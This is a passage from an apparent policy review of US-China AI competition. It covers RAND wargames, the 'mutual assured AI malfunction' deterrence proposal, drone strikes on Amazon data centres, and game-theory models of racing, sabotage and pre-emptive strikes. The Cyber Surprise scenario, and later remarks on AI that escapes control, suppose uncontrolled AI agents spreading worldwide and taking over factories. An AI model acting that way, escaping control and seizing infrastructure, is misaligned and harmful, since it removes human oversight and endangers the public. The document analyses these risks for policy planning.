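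Players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame. They could buy time by strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. However, players also said they would lean towards more aggressive and preventive action if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. A government in that position feels growing pressure to act before it has better evidence, even though it has good reason to wait.

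The second turn takes place one week later, after investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading worldwide and taking over factories. A president who had spent the first week preparing to fight China would now need its help. Players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing to be in place before any such crisis.

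In Two Moonshots, by contrast, players' interest in an entente depended on how worried they already were about AI safety. A confirmed common enemy seems to persuade players to cooperate, much as it did in some of the games that Avin and colleagues ran. The organisers of Cyber Surprise made cooperation easier by confirming who was responsible. In a real crisis, American officials might suspect that the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, or that Beijing had released them deliberately and was denying it. Players evidently saw this problem, because they asked for ways to trace an agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack.

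They remained wary of China even after the second briefing, and wanted ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage while America was busy. Some also wanted to attack the rogue agents directly. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. If the data centre were in China, isolating it would need Beijing's cooperation, and using an electromagnetic pulse weapon could start a war between two nuclear powers.

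In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably take more AI, and they wanted a plan to develop and deploy it rapidly. Even an attack by an AI that nobody controls could therefore speed up the buildup. An emergency American programme to build defensive AI would look very much like a moonshot to Beijing.

### Nobody answers for China

Other governments can also use the Day After method, so the players need not all be on the American side. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. They faced a crisis in which criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing. These exercises widen the range of governments a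 little, but each group still makes decisions for one government, and the adversary is a criminal gang. A session in which Chinese officials learned of an American moonshot would be far more useful for judging how a rival reacts, but much harder to arrange.

The lack of a Chinese reply matters most for the aggressive options. If the committee in Two Moonshots recommends a cyberattack on the Chinese programme, China might disconnect its data centres from outside networks, attack American ones in return or do nothing. The players never find out, because the scenario moves on to an American company's request for help. Players who favour an entente likewise don't learn whether Beijing would accept one, so neither group has to deal with the consequences of its advice.

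*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise that does have an opponent. In July 2026, members of Congress played the American side over three moves, and an AI agent played China. The agent concentrated on disrupting the contractors who move the US military's supplies. When the Americans spread their defences widely, it attacked the undefended software that forecast demand and scheduled cargo, and began corrupting the data. An American plan that sounded sensible in discussion could therefore fail because the other side attacked somewhere else. Like an American player, an AI agent is only a stand-in for Chinese officials, but it does respond to the other side's moves. RAND's two-player game, Breakwater, also lets the rival respond.

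The options that staff give the players also affect the results. This is realistic, since presidents' advisers do work from papers written by their staff, but in these exercises the organisers are the staff. A group will discuss sabotage if it is on the list but may never bring it up otherwise, so a difference between two groups given different lists wouldn't show that one was more warlike. The organisers of Robot Insurgency also made small changes to the scenario and options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so even groups that played the same exercise didn't face quite the same choice.

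The choice of players also matters. Robot Insurgency had 50 players across its four runs, and only 17 were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts, most of them senior. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts. Some of the officials were very experienced, including former deputy secretaries, and would know much better than an analyst what a department can do in a week.

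RAND found many of its government players through their work on AI policy or interest in it, and others through recommendations from its own AI experts. This was a reasonable way to find people who could follow the briefing, but it probably also produced a group that takes AGI more seriously than a real cabinet would. If a real Principals Committee faced a Chinese moonshot, its members might first argue about whether AGI warranted a meeting.

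## Superintelligence Strategy: sabotage as a deterrent

RAND's *Two Moonshots* left out the rival's response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on that response, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect each superpower to sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate the world through AI, which gives both little reason to try.

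Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper bases its claims about what governments would do on an argument about what they want, not on a wargame.

### Why a rival would act

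The scenario begins when a government tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly considers an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a US congressional commission recommended such a programme in 2024.

Beijing would expect this programme to leave China at America's mercy if America controlled its superintelligence, and to endanger everyone if it didn't. American promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, add that even America's allies would have reason to worry, because they would also suffer if the AI escaped.

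"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves, instead of helping people do it as they do today. A rival a few months behind might never catch up, and people would have little time to check what the AIs were designing.

A crash programme might therefore be self-defeating. It would need data centres so large that China could hardly miss them, and its supporters would be assuming that China would do nothing in response.

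### The escalation ladder

Under MAIM, governments watch each other's largest AI projects for signs that a recursion is near. If they find any signs, they can respond with increasing force.

| Step | What the worried state does | What the target notices |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what its rival is building and how far it has got | Nothing, if it works |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly slows or spoils the project | Poor results that might be bad luck |
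| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts data centres or the systems they depend on | A hostile act |
| Kinetic strike | Attacks data centres with weapons | An act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | A general conflict, or the threat of one |

Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic strikes would probably be unnecessary, and say they aren't advocating attacks. They think MAIM mostly describes a situation that already exists, since AI companies are easy to spy on and data centres are easy to hit. Their recommendations are meant to make that situation less dangerous.

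"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the two sides discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyber weapons would give leaders an alternative to missiles, and building data centres far from cities would reduce the number of people a strike might kill. Inspections could help each side tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might eventually do the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its owner's secrets.

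Superintelligence Strategy recommends leaving AI projects somewhat vulnerable, because a state that puts its data centres deep underground looks as if it is preparing to ignore its rivals' threats. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that building underground would work. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual, and during those years rivals could sabotage the site or threaten other targets.

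Mazarr points out that MAIM is roughly the opposite of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so each knew that an attack would bring retaliation. MAIM requires both sides to remain vulnerable to a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but say that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the rules of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM works by stopping a rival's AI project and doesn't need retaliation.

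For sabotage to work as a deterrent, a rival has to notice a state's bid for AI dominance in time and recognise that it has crossed a line. The sabotage must then do lasting damage without starting a war that leaves everyone worse off.

### Noticing in time

An intelligence recursion is much harder to see than a data centre, because it can happen inside buildings that have been there for years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on nations observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. In *AI 2027*, China relies on spies.

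MAIM therefore depends on AI companies continuing to leak. They do for now, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most of them as remarkably lax. But companies have ordinary reasons to improve their security, such as keeping their models away from criminals and competitors. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Companies would have to be secure enough to stop terrorists but not Chinese intelligence. That is an awkward goal, though it may be possible because intelligence agencies are much better at breaking in.

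A rival with enough access to sabotage a model may be able to steal it instead, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*.

Even a rival with good spies needs time to detect a recursion and decide how to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Suppose a rival needs two months to notice and another month to decide. If the recursion takes nine months, roughly the time *AI 2027* allows between automated coding and superintelligence, the rival has six months left to act. If it takes three weeks, a red line at recursion is pointless because the recursion will be over before the rival notices.

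As a fallback for that case, Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections, which could allow states to set an earlier red line with more time to spare. This is sensible, but MAIM would then depend on the cooperation it is supposed to help bring about.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but under MAIM a government that overestimates its rival may attack, whereas it might otherwise respond by spending more on its own AI.

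### Where the line is

Rehman and colleagues at RAND see no obvious threshold at which a state should launch an attack. They fear that each side would scrutinise the other's AI programme almost to the point of paranoia, creating what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Even fairly accurate intelligence could lead states to attack mostly the wrong projects when real cases are rare. In an invented example, 5 of 100 suspicious projects are really starting a recursion. Intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of the real cases and wrongly accuse 10% of the others, so on average they raise the alarm about 4.5 real recursions and 9.5 harmless projects. If every alarm led to an attack, about two attacks in three would hit a project that posed no immediate threat.

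Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does have a red line, which is a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people. They agree that "AGI" would be far too vague, but they think deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be.

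The comparison with a power grid failure is weaker than it looks, because the two sides might disagree about whether a recursion had started. Both would know that a blackout had happened, even if they disagreed about whether it was bad enough to justify retaliation.

A recursion may also have no clear beginning. AI might do 60% of a company's research one year, 90% the next and nearly all of it the year after, and no single step would seem worth a war. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from a thousand small advances, spread unevenly across different fields. If he is right, a rival could keep waiting for a decisive moment that never comes. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, so those companies are already heading for the red line, and someone would have to decide how close to let them get.

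### How much an attack would delay

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues don't think the threat of sabotage is credible. They say neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

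These arguments are partly about different targets. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, while stopping one giant project might take only a few. China's concentrated project in *AI 2027* would be easier to stop than America's several leading companies, because if one American company lost its data centres, the government could move the work to another.

Chip deliveries also limit the damage from an attack. A project whose stock of chips doubles every year will receive as many chips over the next twelve months as it now owns. If an attack destroyed all its chips, it could return to its present size within a year, and if the attack destroyed half, within about seven months. This assumes that deliveries continue and that there are buildings to put the chips in.

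A longer delay would also require stopping chip deliveries, and stopping those to American companies would mostly mean attacking or blockading Taiwan. A plan that begins with quiet interference in a rival's project could therefore lead to a conflict over Taiwan, the most dangerous issue in the US-China rivalry.

A delay of several months might still let a close rival take the lead. But the victim would have the same reason to sabotage the new leader, and much less moral reason to hold back. In RAND's one-round model of the race, the two countries sabotage each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated.

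### Amazon's data centres in the Iran war

Iran has provided some real evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), confirmed in early March that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS warned that recovery would take a long time.

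The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and firefighting sometimes caused water damage. Much of the damage remained more than six months later. Haranas reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) that AWS had given up on restoring data stored only in one of its three UAE "availability zones", groups of data centres designed to fail separately. AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones.

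Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the drone strikes and said they had targeted Amazon because it supported the US military. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) covers a further claim, made in July, of a cruise missile attack that only Iran has reported. AWS reported damage at one Bahrain site in March and in several zones by September, which is consistent with a later attack but doesn't prove one.

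The attacks show that drones can put a large commercial data centre out of action for months, even with a near miss. An attacker can disable the site by ruining the building, power supply or cooling, without destroying every chip. Backups at nearby sites may not help either. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* suggests that separate zones offer limited protection when an attack damages several in the same region.

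But most of AWS's customers recovered by restoring backups or copying surviving data, then moving their work to other parts of the world. An AI project that kept copies of its model weights elsewhere could do the same if it had spare chips, though moving a large training run would be much harder than moving a company's website. Amazon as a whole hardly slowed down. It planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, and AWS earned a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the strikes.

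Iran was already at war with the United States when it launched these strikes, and the reason it gave had nothing to do with stopping superintelligence. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether China would attack an American training site in peacetime, or how America would respond. Bahrain and the UAE are also much closer to Iran than Virginia or Texas is to China.

### What the target would do next

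Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would start a war over AI in the near future. Policymakers have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and a president would have trouble explaining why thousands of people might die over a training run.

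Rendall and colleagues have weaker doubts about the threat of sabotage if the danger becomes obvious. America risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think either side might take that risk to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when an attack could do the most good, and becomes believable when there may be very little time left.

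Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will come to treat a bid for superintelligence as something close to an act of war, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Sabotage, which Rehman and colleagues call unilateral and coercive, would then count as self-defence. Such norms may develop, but both sides would need to accept them before the first attack, and the country in the lead has an obvious reason to refuse.

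Warnings are also difficult to send under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage discourages a bid for AI dominance even if a state doesn't know who attacked it, and that early, limited attacks can warn a rival that it has gone too far. But a covert attack can hardly warn a victim that puts the poor results down to bad luck or blames the wrong country. To send a clear message, an attacker has to reveal itself, which gives up the deniability that made covert sabotage safer than a missile strike.

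Cyberattacks on the power supply are especially worrying. Hendrycks and Khoja's example shows that American generals might consider a nuclear response to a devastating attack on infrastructure. An attack intended to switch off a data centre could spread to the surrounding power grid. China might see this as a mid-level escalation while America saw it as much more serious.

Fear could make the nuclear rivalry more dangerous even if nobody attacks. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state losing ground might automate some nuclear launch decisions, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Two governments that misjudged each other's AI could also both expect to win a war, and one might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

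### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman and colleagues raise what may be the most serious objection. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well continue the programme.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that a state values dominance at 100 and continued rivalry without a bid at 50. If it makes a bid, rivals stop it with probability *s*, leaving it with an outcome worth *L*. The threat deters it only if

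100(1 − *s*) + *L* × *s* < 50.

If sabotage merely returns the state to where it would have been without the bid, *L* is 50. The expected payoff from bidding is then never below 50, so even near-certain sabotage doesn't deter the state. If the attack leaves the state much worse off, say with *L* at 20, rivals need a better than 62.5% chance of stopping the project to deter it.

So deterrence depends on the attack doing more than cancelling a country's bid for AI dominance, such as wrecking its ordinary AI industry too. But Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that states can spare ordinary AI services, and they prefer limited attacks to destructive ones. These measures make MAIM safer by reducing the harm from an attack, but that also makes the threat less frightening.

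Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if a state raced on regardless. The threat would force the state to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. It might also choose less risky methods than a recursion. If it kept hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would learn that it was hostile and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". They don't believe a state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

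This is a reasonable defence of a more modest policy, since slowing a rival down and learning about its intentions both have some value. But the "sober next steps" would presumably include serious attacks, so if deterrence fails, MAIM leads towards the war it was meant to prevent. Mazarr adds that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could block the attack altogether. A determined government might therefore respond to MAIM by going faster.

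MAIM also has a limited life. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, after which rivals could no longer find the project by looking for giant data centres. They also consider nuclear deterrence almost certain to fail in the long run. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can verify an agreement, and the shorter period lowers the risk. If deterrence had a 2% chance of failing each year, the risk would be about 10% over five years but 64% over fifty.

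The best argument for MAIM may be that it gives governments a reason to accept inspections. China is unlikely to let foreigners inspect its data centres merely because they ask, but both China and America might agree if the alternative were constant sabotage. A credible threat of sabotage would also give China some of the leverage it lacked in the AI Futures Project's Optimal China game.

### Restraint and resilience

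Mazarr instead proposes a policy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. America would gather better intelligence on AI abroad, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society much harder to disrupt.

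Resilience is the most important part. America would hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and keep spare capacity in case an attack succeeded. It would also strengthen its cybersecurity and prepare people to cope when essential systems fail. As in the Cold War, the aim is that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. MAIM's supporters would see some of these measures as preparations for a bid for dominance.

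Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. If AI improves unevenly, and new discoveries take years to test and manufacture, neither country may ever reach a point where it can impose its will on the other. The greater danger would then be a series of smaller threats, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and systems that escape control. He notes that neither Washington nor Beijing currently seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts mostly see a long competition over how widely countries use AI.

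Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change this. A promise not to attack would be hardest to keep at that point, because keeping it might mean accepting permanent domination. The plan also requires America to hide its AI sites while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each would know less about the other, and the fear of a secret breakthrough would grow. He hopes resilience would make each side less afraid of what it can't see.

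Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which America would prepare to survive a dangerous period without having to win the race or slow it down. It would protect its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A government that expects to survive a rival's temporary lead has less reason to attack before the rival gains it.

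This has a practical advantage over MAIM, because America could begin without China's agreement and without knowing exactly how advanced Chinese AI was. Better defences would also help against criminals and rogue AI. In July 2026, RAND argued that even modest advantages in resilience could help a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition. A country that wins the sprint but suffers repeated AI accidents might not keep its lead for long.

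Rideout depends on having time to respond, however. If a rival needs three years to turn its AI lead into weapons that could disarm America, and America can develop countermeasures in two, America can wait. If the rival needs only six months, waiting could be fatal. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The strategy is much more attractive to those who, like James Fearon, think a nuclear deterrent would be very hard to defeat.

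Rendall and colleagues would rather avoid the race. They find little public evidence that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and warn that constant American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues want the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, or at least to share what they learn. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about technology to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too.

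Sharing safety research takes little effort and requires little trust between the two sides. It would reduce the danger that a rival loses control of its AI. But a rival that keeps control would still be frightening, and better safety research might even help it succeed.

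## Breakwater and the mathematical models of the race

Breakwater, a game RAND released in April 2026, has two players, each in charge of a rival AI power. They choose how much to invest, how much to keep secret and which offensive measures to take, without knowing when a breakthrough will come.

The unknown date of the breakthrough should reduce a problem with Intelligence Rising, where a team can attack on the last turn and escape the consequences. If each turn has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of a breakthrough that ends the game, a player who attacks has a 90% chance of facing an angry rival on the next turn. Secrecy about a lead gives the rival less reason to attack, but a player who hides everything can't show that it is behind, and the rival may assume the worst.

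RAND has also modeled similar choices with equations that show how large a prize or a danger must be to change a country's best choice.

### When racing is the best reply

In the one-round model by Abraham and colleagues, each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster, less safe one. The table gives each country's expected payoff, with Country 1's first, using the same invented values as before: 100 for reaching AGI first, 40 for coming second, a 20% chance of being first for a country that holds back alone, and a shared loss of 10.

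| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

The 42, for example, is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 − 10. Country 1 does better by accelerating whether Country 2 holds back (78 against 70) or accelerates (60 against 42). The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 60, when they could have had 70 by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

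Racing is the best reply as long as the gain from accelerating, here 18 points, is larger than the shared loss. Changing any one of the assumptions can reverse this result.

| Change to the example | Gain from accelerating | Shared cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | Both race |
| Racing is more dangerous | 18 | 25 | Restraint is possible |
| Coming second is worth 70 | 9 | 10 | Restraint is possible |
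| Holding back alone leaves a 40% chance of being first | 6 | 10 | Restraint is possible |

A government could therefore favour restraint without being especially afraid of AI. It might expect to copy the winner cheaply, or doubt that cutting corners on safety would speed up its progress much.

Mutual restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because a country that expects its rival to race should still race. In this model, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared loss. With a gain of 18 and a loss of 25, that threshold is 72%. If the loss were 100, it would be 18%. The more a country fears disaster, the less it needs to trust its rival, and inspections help by increasing that trust.

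Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In this model's terms, they think the shared cost is larger than the gain from accelerating. President Trump appears to disagree. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies an enormous gap between first and second place. The disagreement is over which values to put into the model, so the algebra can't settle it.

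Oddly, once the rival is racing, the shared harm no longer affects a country's decision in the model, because both countries suffer it whether one of them races or both do. A country would not hold back alone even if catastrophe were nearly certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two countries racing to pre-empt each other, has a similar result. The harm from ruin appears in every player's payoff but cancels out when a player compares its options, and adding more players doesn't change this.

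This depends on one racer being as dangerous as two, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. If one racer lowers everyone's payoff by 25 and two lower it by 50, a country facing a racing rival gets 27 by holding back and 20 by racing too. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

A difference in safety between the two countries can have the opposite effect. *Strategic Preemption* suggests extending its model so that players choose how much to spend on safety, in which case the risk depends on who builds the AGI. Suppose a government believes that its own AGI would have a 20% chance of causing ruin and its rival's would have a 30% chance. It then has a safety reason to build AGI first, and its rival can have the same reason if it believes its own AGI would be the safer one.

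### When the race goes on for years

Real governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If both know exactly when the game will end, repeating it doesn't encourage restraint. Neither can punish the other for cheating in the last round, so both race in it. Neither then has anything to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A publicly known deadline, like the twelve months in Two Moonshots, could therefore make restraint harder.

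An unknown date makes restraint possible if each country threatens to race for good once the other one starts. Game theorists call this a "grim trigger". The countries also earn something in every round before AGI arrives, from ordinary AI products for example. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If a round without AGI pays each country *C* when both hold back, *D* when both race and *F* when it races alone, the threat keeps the peace provided that

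*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p* / (1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*) × *G* + *p* × (*F* − *D*),

where *c* is the shared cost and *G* is the gain from accelerating. The left side is what a country loses by starting a race, and the right side is the temporary benefit of being the only one racing.

In this example, *G* is still 18 and *c* is still 10, the values that produced a race when the countries chose only once. Setting *C* to 5, *D* to 3 and *F* to 8 means that racing alone also gives a higher payoff in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that starts a race loses 28 and gains 6.3, so restraint holds easily. At 50%, it loses 12 and gains 11.5, so restraint barely holds. At 80%, it loses 10.5 and gains 15.4, so restraint collapses. Players of Intelligence Rising also found it much easier to stop while advanced AI was a few years away. The comparison is loose, though,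 because Abraham and colleagues keep the chance fixed throughout a game, but in reality it would probably rise as research advances. Countries that foresaw the rise might abandon restraint sooner.

The threat works only if each country can tell when the other has started racing. A visible buildup helps, since a country can hardly hide a doubling of its data centre construction. But in this model accelerating also means neglecting safety, and a company's decision to cancel safety tests doesn't show up in satellite images.

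*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when self-interest would lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, cites earlier work in which uncertainty about relative capability makes a moratorium stable in more situations. A country that isn't sure it would win presumably gives up less by stopping. Rendall and colleagues worry that the same uncertainty could be severely destabilising, because it raises fears that the balance of power is shifting. Both effects seem plausible. A moratorium model covers only whether countries will stop, and once a country can also attack, a mistaken belief that it is losing becomes much more dangerous.

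### From mutual sabotage to pre-emptive strikes

Philip Root adds sabotage and attack in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which RAND published in June 2026. He begins with a single-round game between the United States and China. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

In an invented example of how this can happen, each country gains 5 points of growth if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gains 6 and its victim gains 1. Each country therefore does better by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (6 against 5) or sabotages (2 against 1).

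Root then introduces "wonder weapons", powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Sabotage can now improve a country's chance of getting the weapon first, as well as protect it from slower growth. If that chance rises by 20 percentage points and the weapon is worth 20 points, the gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival increases from 1 point to 5.

Root next models a repeated game and finds that repetition makes the competition worse, whereas in the model by Abraham and colleagues it can make restraint possible. The difference may come from what carries over between rounds. The threat of future punishment discourages cheating if every round starts afresh, but early sabotage becomes more attractive if damage accumulates. For example, a country that grows at 1% a year for ten years instead of 5% ends up about a third smaller and is less able to retaliate.

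The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes things even worse, because each country has to worry that the other will strike first. Suppose that suffering a first strike means a loss of 80 and launching one means a loss of 30. A country that would much prefer peace should still strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 37.5%. Its rival can make the same calculation, and preparations that either side makes out of fear will raise the other's estimate of the chance of an attack. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

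Finally, Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that escapes control and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These could make cooperation worthwhile again, at least to keep the technology from spreading. A 3% annual risk of disaster adds up to about 46% over 20 years. If each country would lose 100 points in a disaster, a year of that risk is an expected loss of 3 points. This outweighs the 1 point gained from sabotage in the simple game, but not the 5 points gained once wonder weapons are involved. For cooperation to be worthwhile, the shared danger therefore has to grow faster than the military gain.

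James Fearon, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives some reason to think it might. He thinks AGI is more likely to put biological, chemical and radiological weapons within reach of individuals and small groups than to cause a war between great powers. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from that spread, and either could reduce the risk by guarding its own models better.

### Why a promise may not be enough

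Fearon is better known for his 1995 general theory of war. War destroys lives and property, so two sides that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to use its strength, but it will have little reason to keep the promise later, and its rival knows this. Better intelligence doesn't solve the problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by Robert Powell in which a shift in power leads to war even though both sides have complete information.

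A two-period model shows when a rival would attack. In the first period, a leader and a follower equally split something worth 100, such as world markets and influence. In the second, the leader has AGI and leaves the follower only *m*. The second period lasts longer, so it counts *w* times as much.

The follower can attack the leader's AI programme in the first period. This costs it *k* and has a probability *s* of working, in which case the equal split continues. To prevent the attack, the leader can offer an extra payment *b* in the first period. The follower's two options are therefore worth

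- waiting: 50 + *b* + *w* × *m*
- attacking: 50 − *k* + *w* × (50*s* + *m*(1 − *s*)).

Attacking is better when

*s* × *w* × (50 − *m*) > *k* + *b*.

The left side is what the follower expects to save by attacking, and the right side is the cost of the attack plus the payment it gives up.

Suppose, with invented values, that an attack has a 60% chance of working and reduces each side's payoff by 15. The second period counts five times as much as the first, and the leader will leave the follower 10 in it. Attacking then saves the follower an expected 0.6 × 5 × 40 = 120. By not attacking, the follower avoids the loss of 15 and can gain at most the 50 that the leader still has to give in the first period, for a total of 65. The follower would therefore attack even if the leader handed over everything it had in that period.

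Yet both would prefer a deal in which the leader gave the follower 35 in the second period. The follower would end up with 225 in total, compared with 205 from attacking, and the leader would get 375, compared with 365 if the follower attacked. But once the leader has AGI, it would gain 5 × 25 = 125 by breaking the promise and giving only 10. The follower can foresee this, so it attacks, and both end up worse off than they would have been under the deal.

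The conclusion depends heavily on *m*. Fearon doubts that AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence, so he thinks even a state with a massive economic and conventional military advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If nuclear weapons guaranteed the follower 46 instead of 10, attacking would save only 12, less than the cost. So if he is right about AGI, the follower has much less motive for war than his general theory would predict. But the follower acts on what it believes *m* to be, so a government that wrongly expected 10 would still attack.

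The follower could also lose far more than 15 by attacking. A 3% chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 5,000 adds 150 to its expected loss, enough to make attacking a bad idea even with *m* at 10. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely a preventive conflict is, and different estimates of the risk of nuclear war would be enough to explain much of that disagreement.

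The speed of progress also matters. If the follower loses its 40 points in ten steps of 4, preventing a single step saves only 12, so it may prefer to wait each time. This supports Mazarr, who expects gradual progress to reduce the temptation to use force. However, a follower that looks ahead will add up all ten steps, and it may worry that an attack is less likely to work later.

Under the inequality, resilience can also reduce the motive for an attack, whether America is ahead or behind, without anyone having to believe a promise. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would make attacks on America's AI industry less likely to succeed, which lowers *s* when America leads. Its countermeasures against a rival's AI-enabled weapons would raise *m* when America is behind.

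### How a leader might reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do to make such a promise believable. They define "trampling" as an attempt to undermine another country's survival. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would commit not to trample its adversaries even if powerful AI made that easy.

They present this as self-interest, since a war with a near-equal rival would do the United States enormous harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though other designs would have been better for winning a nuclear war.

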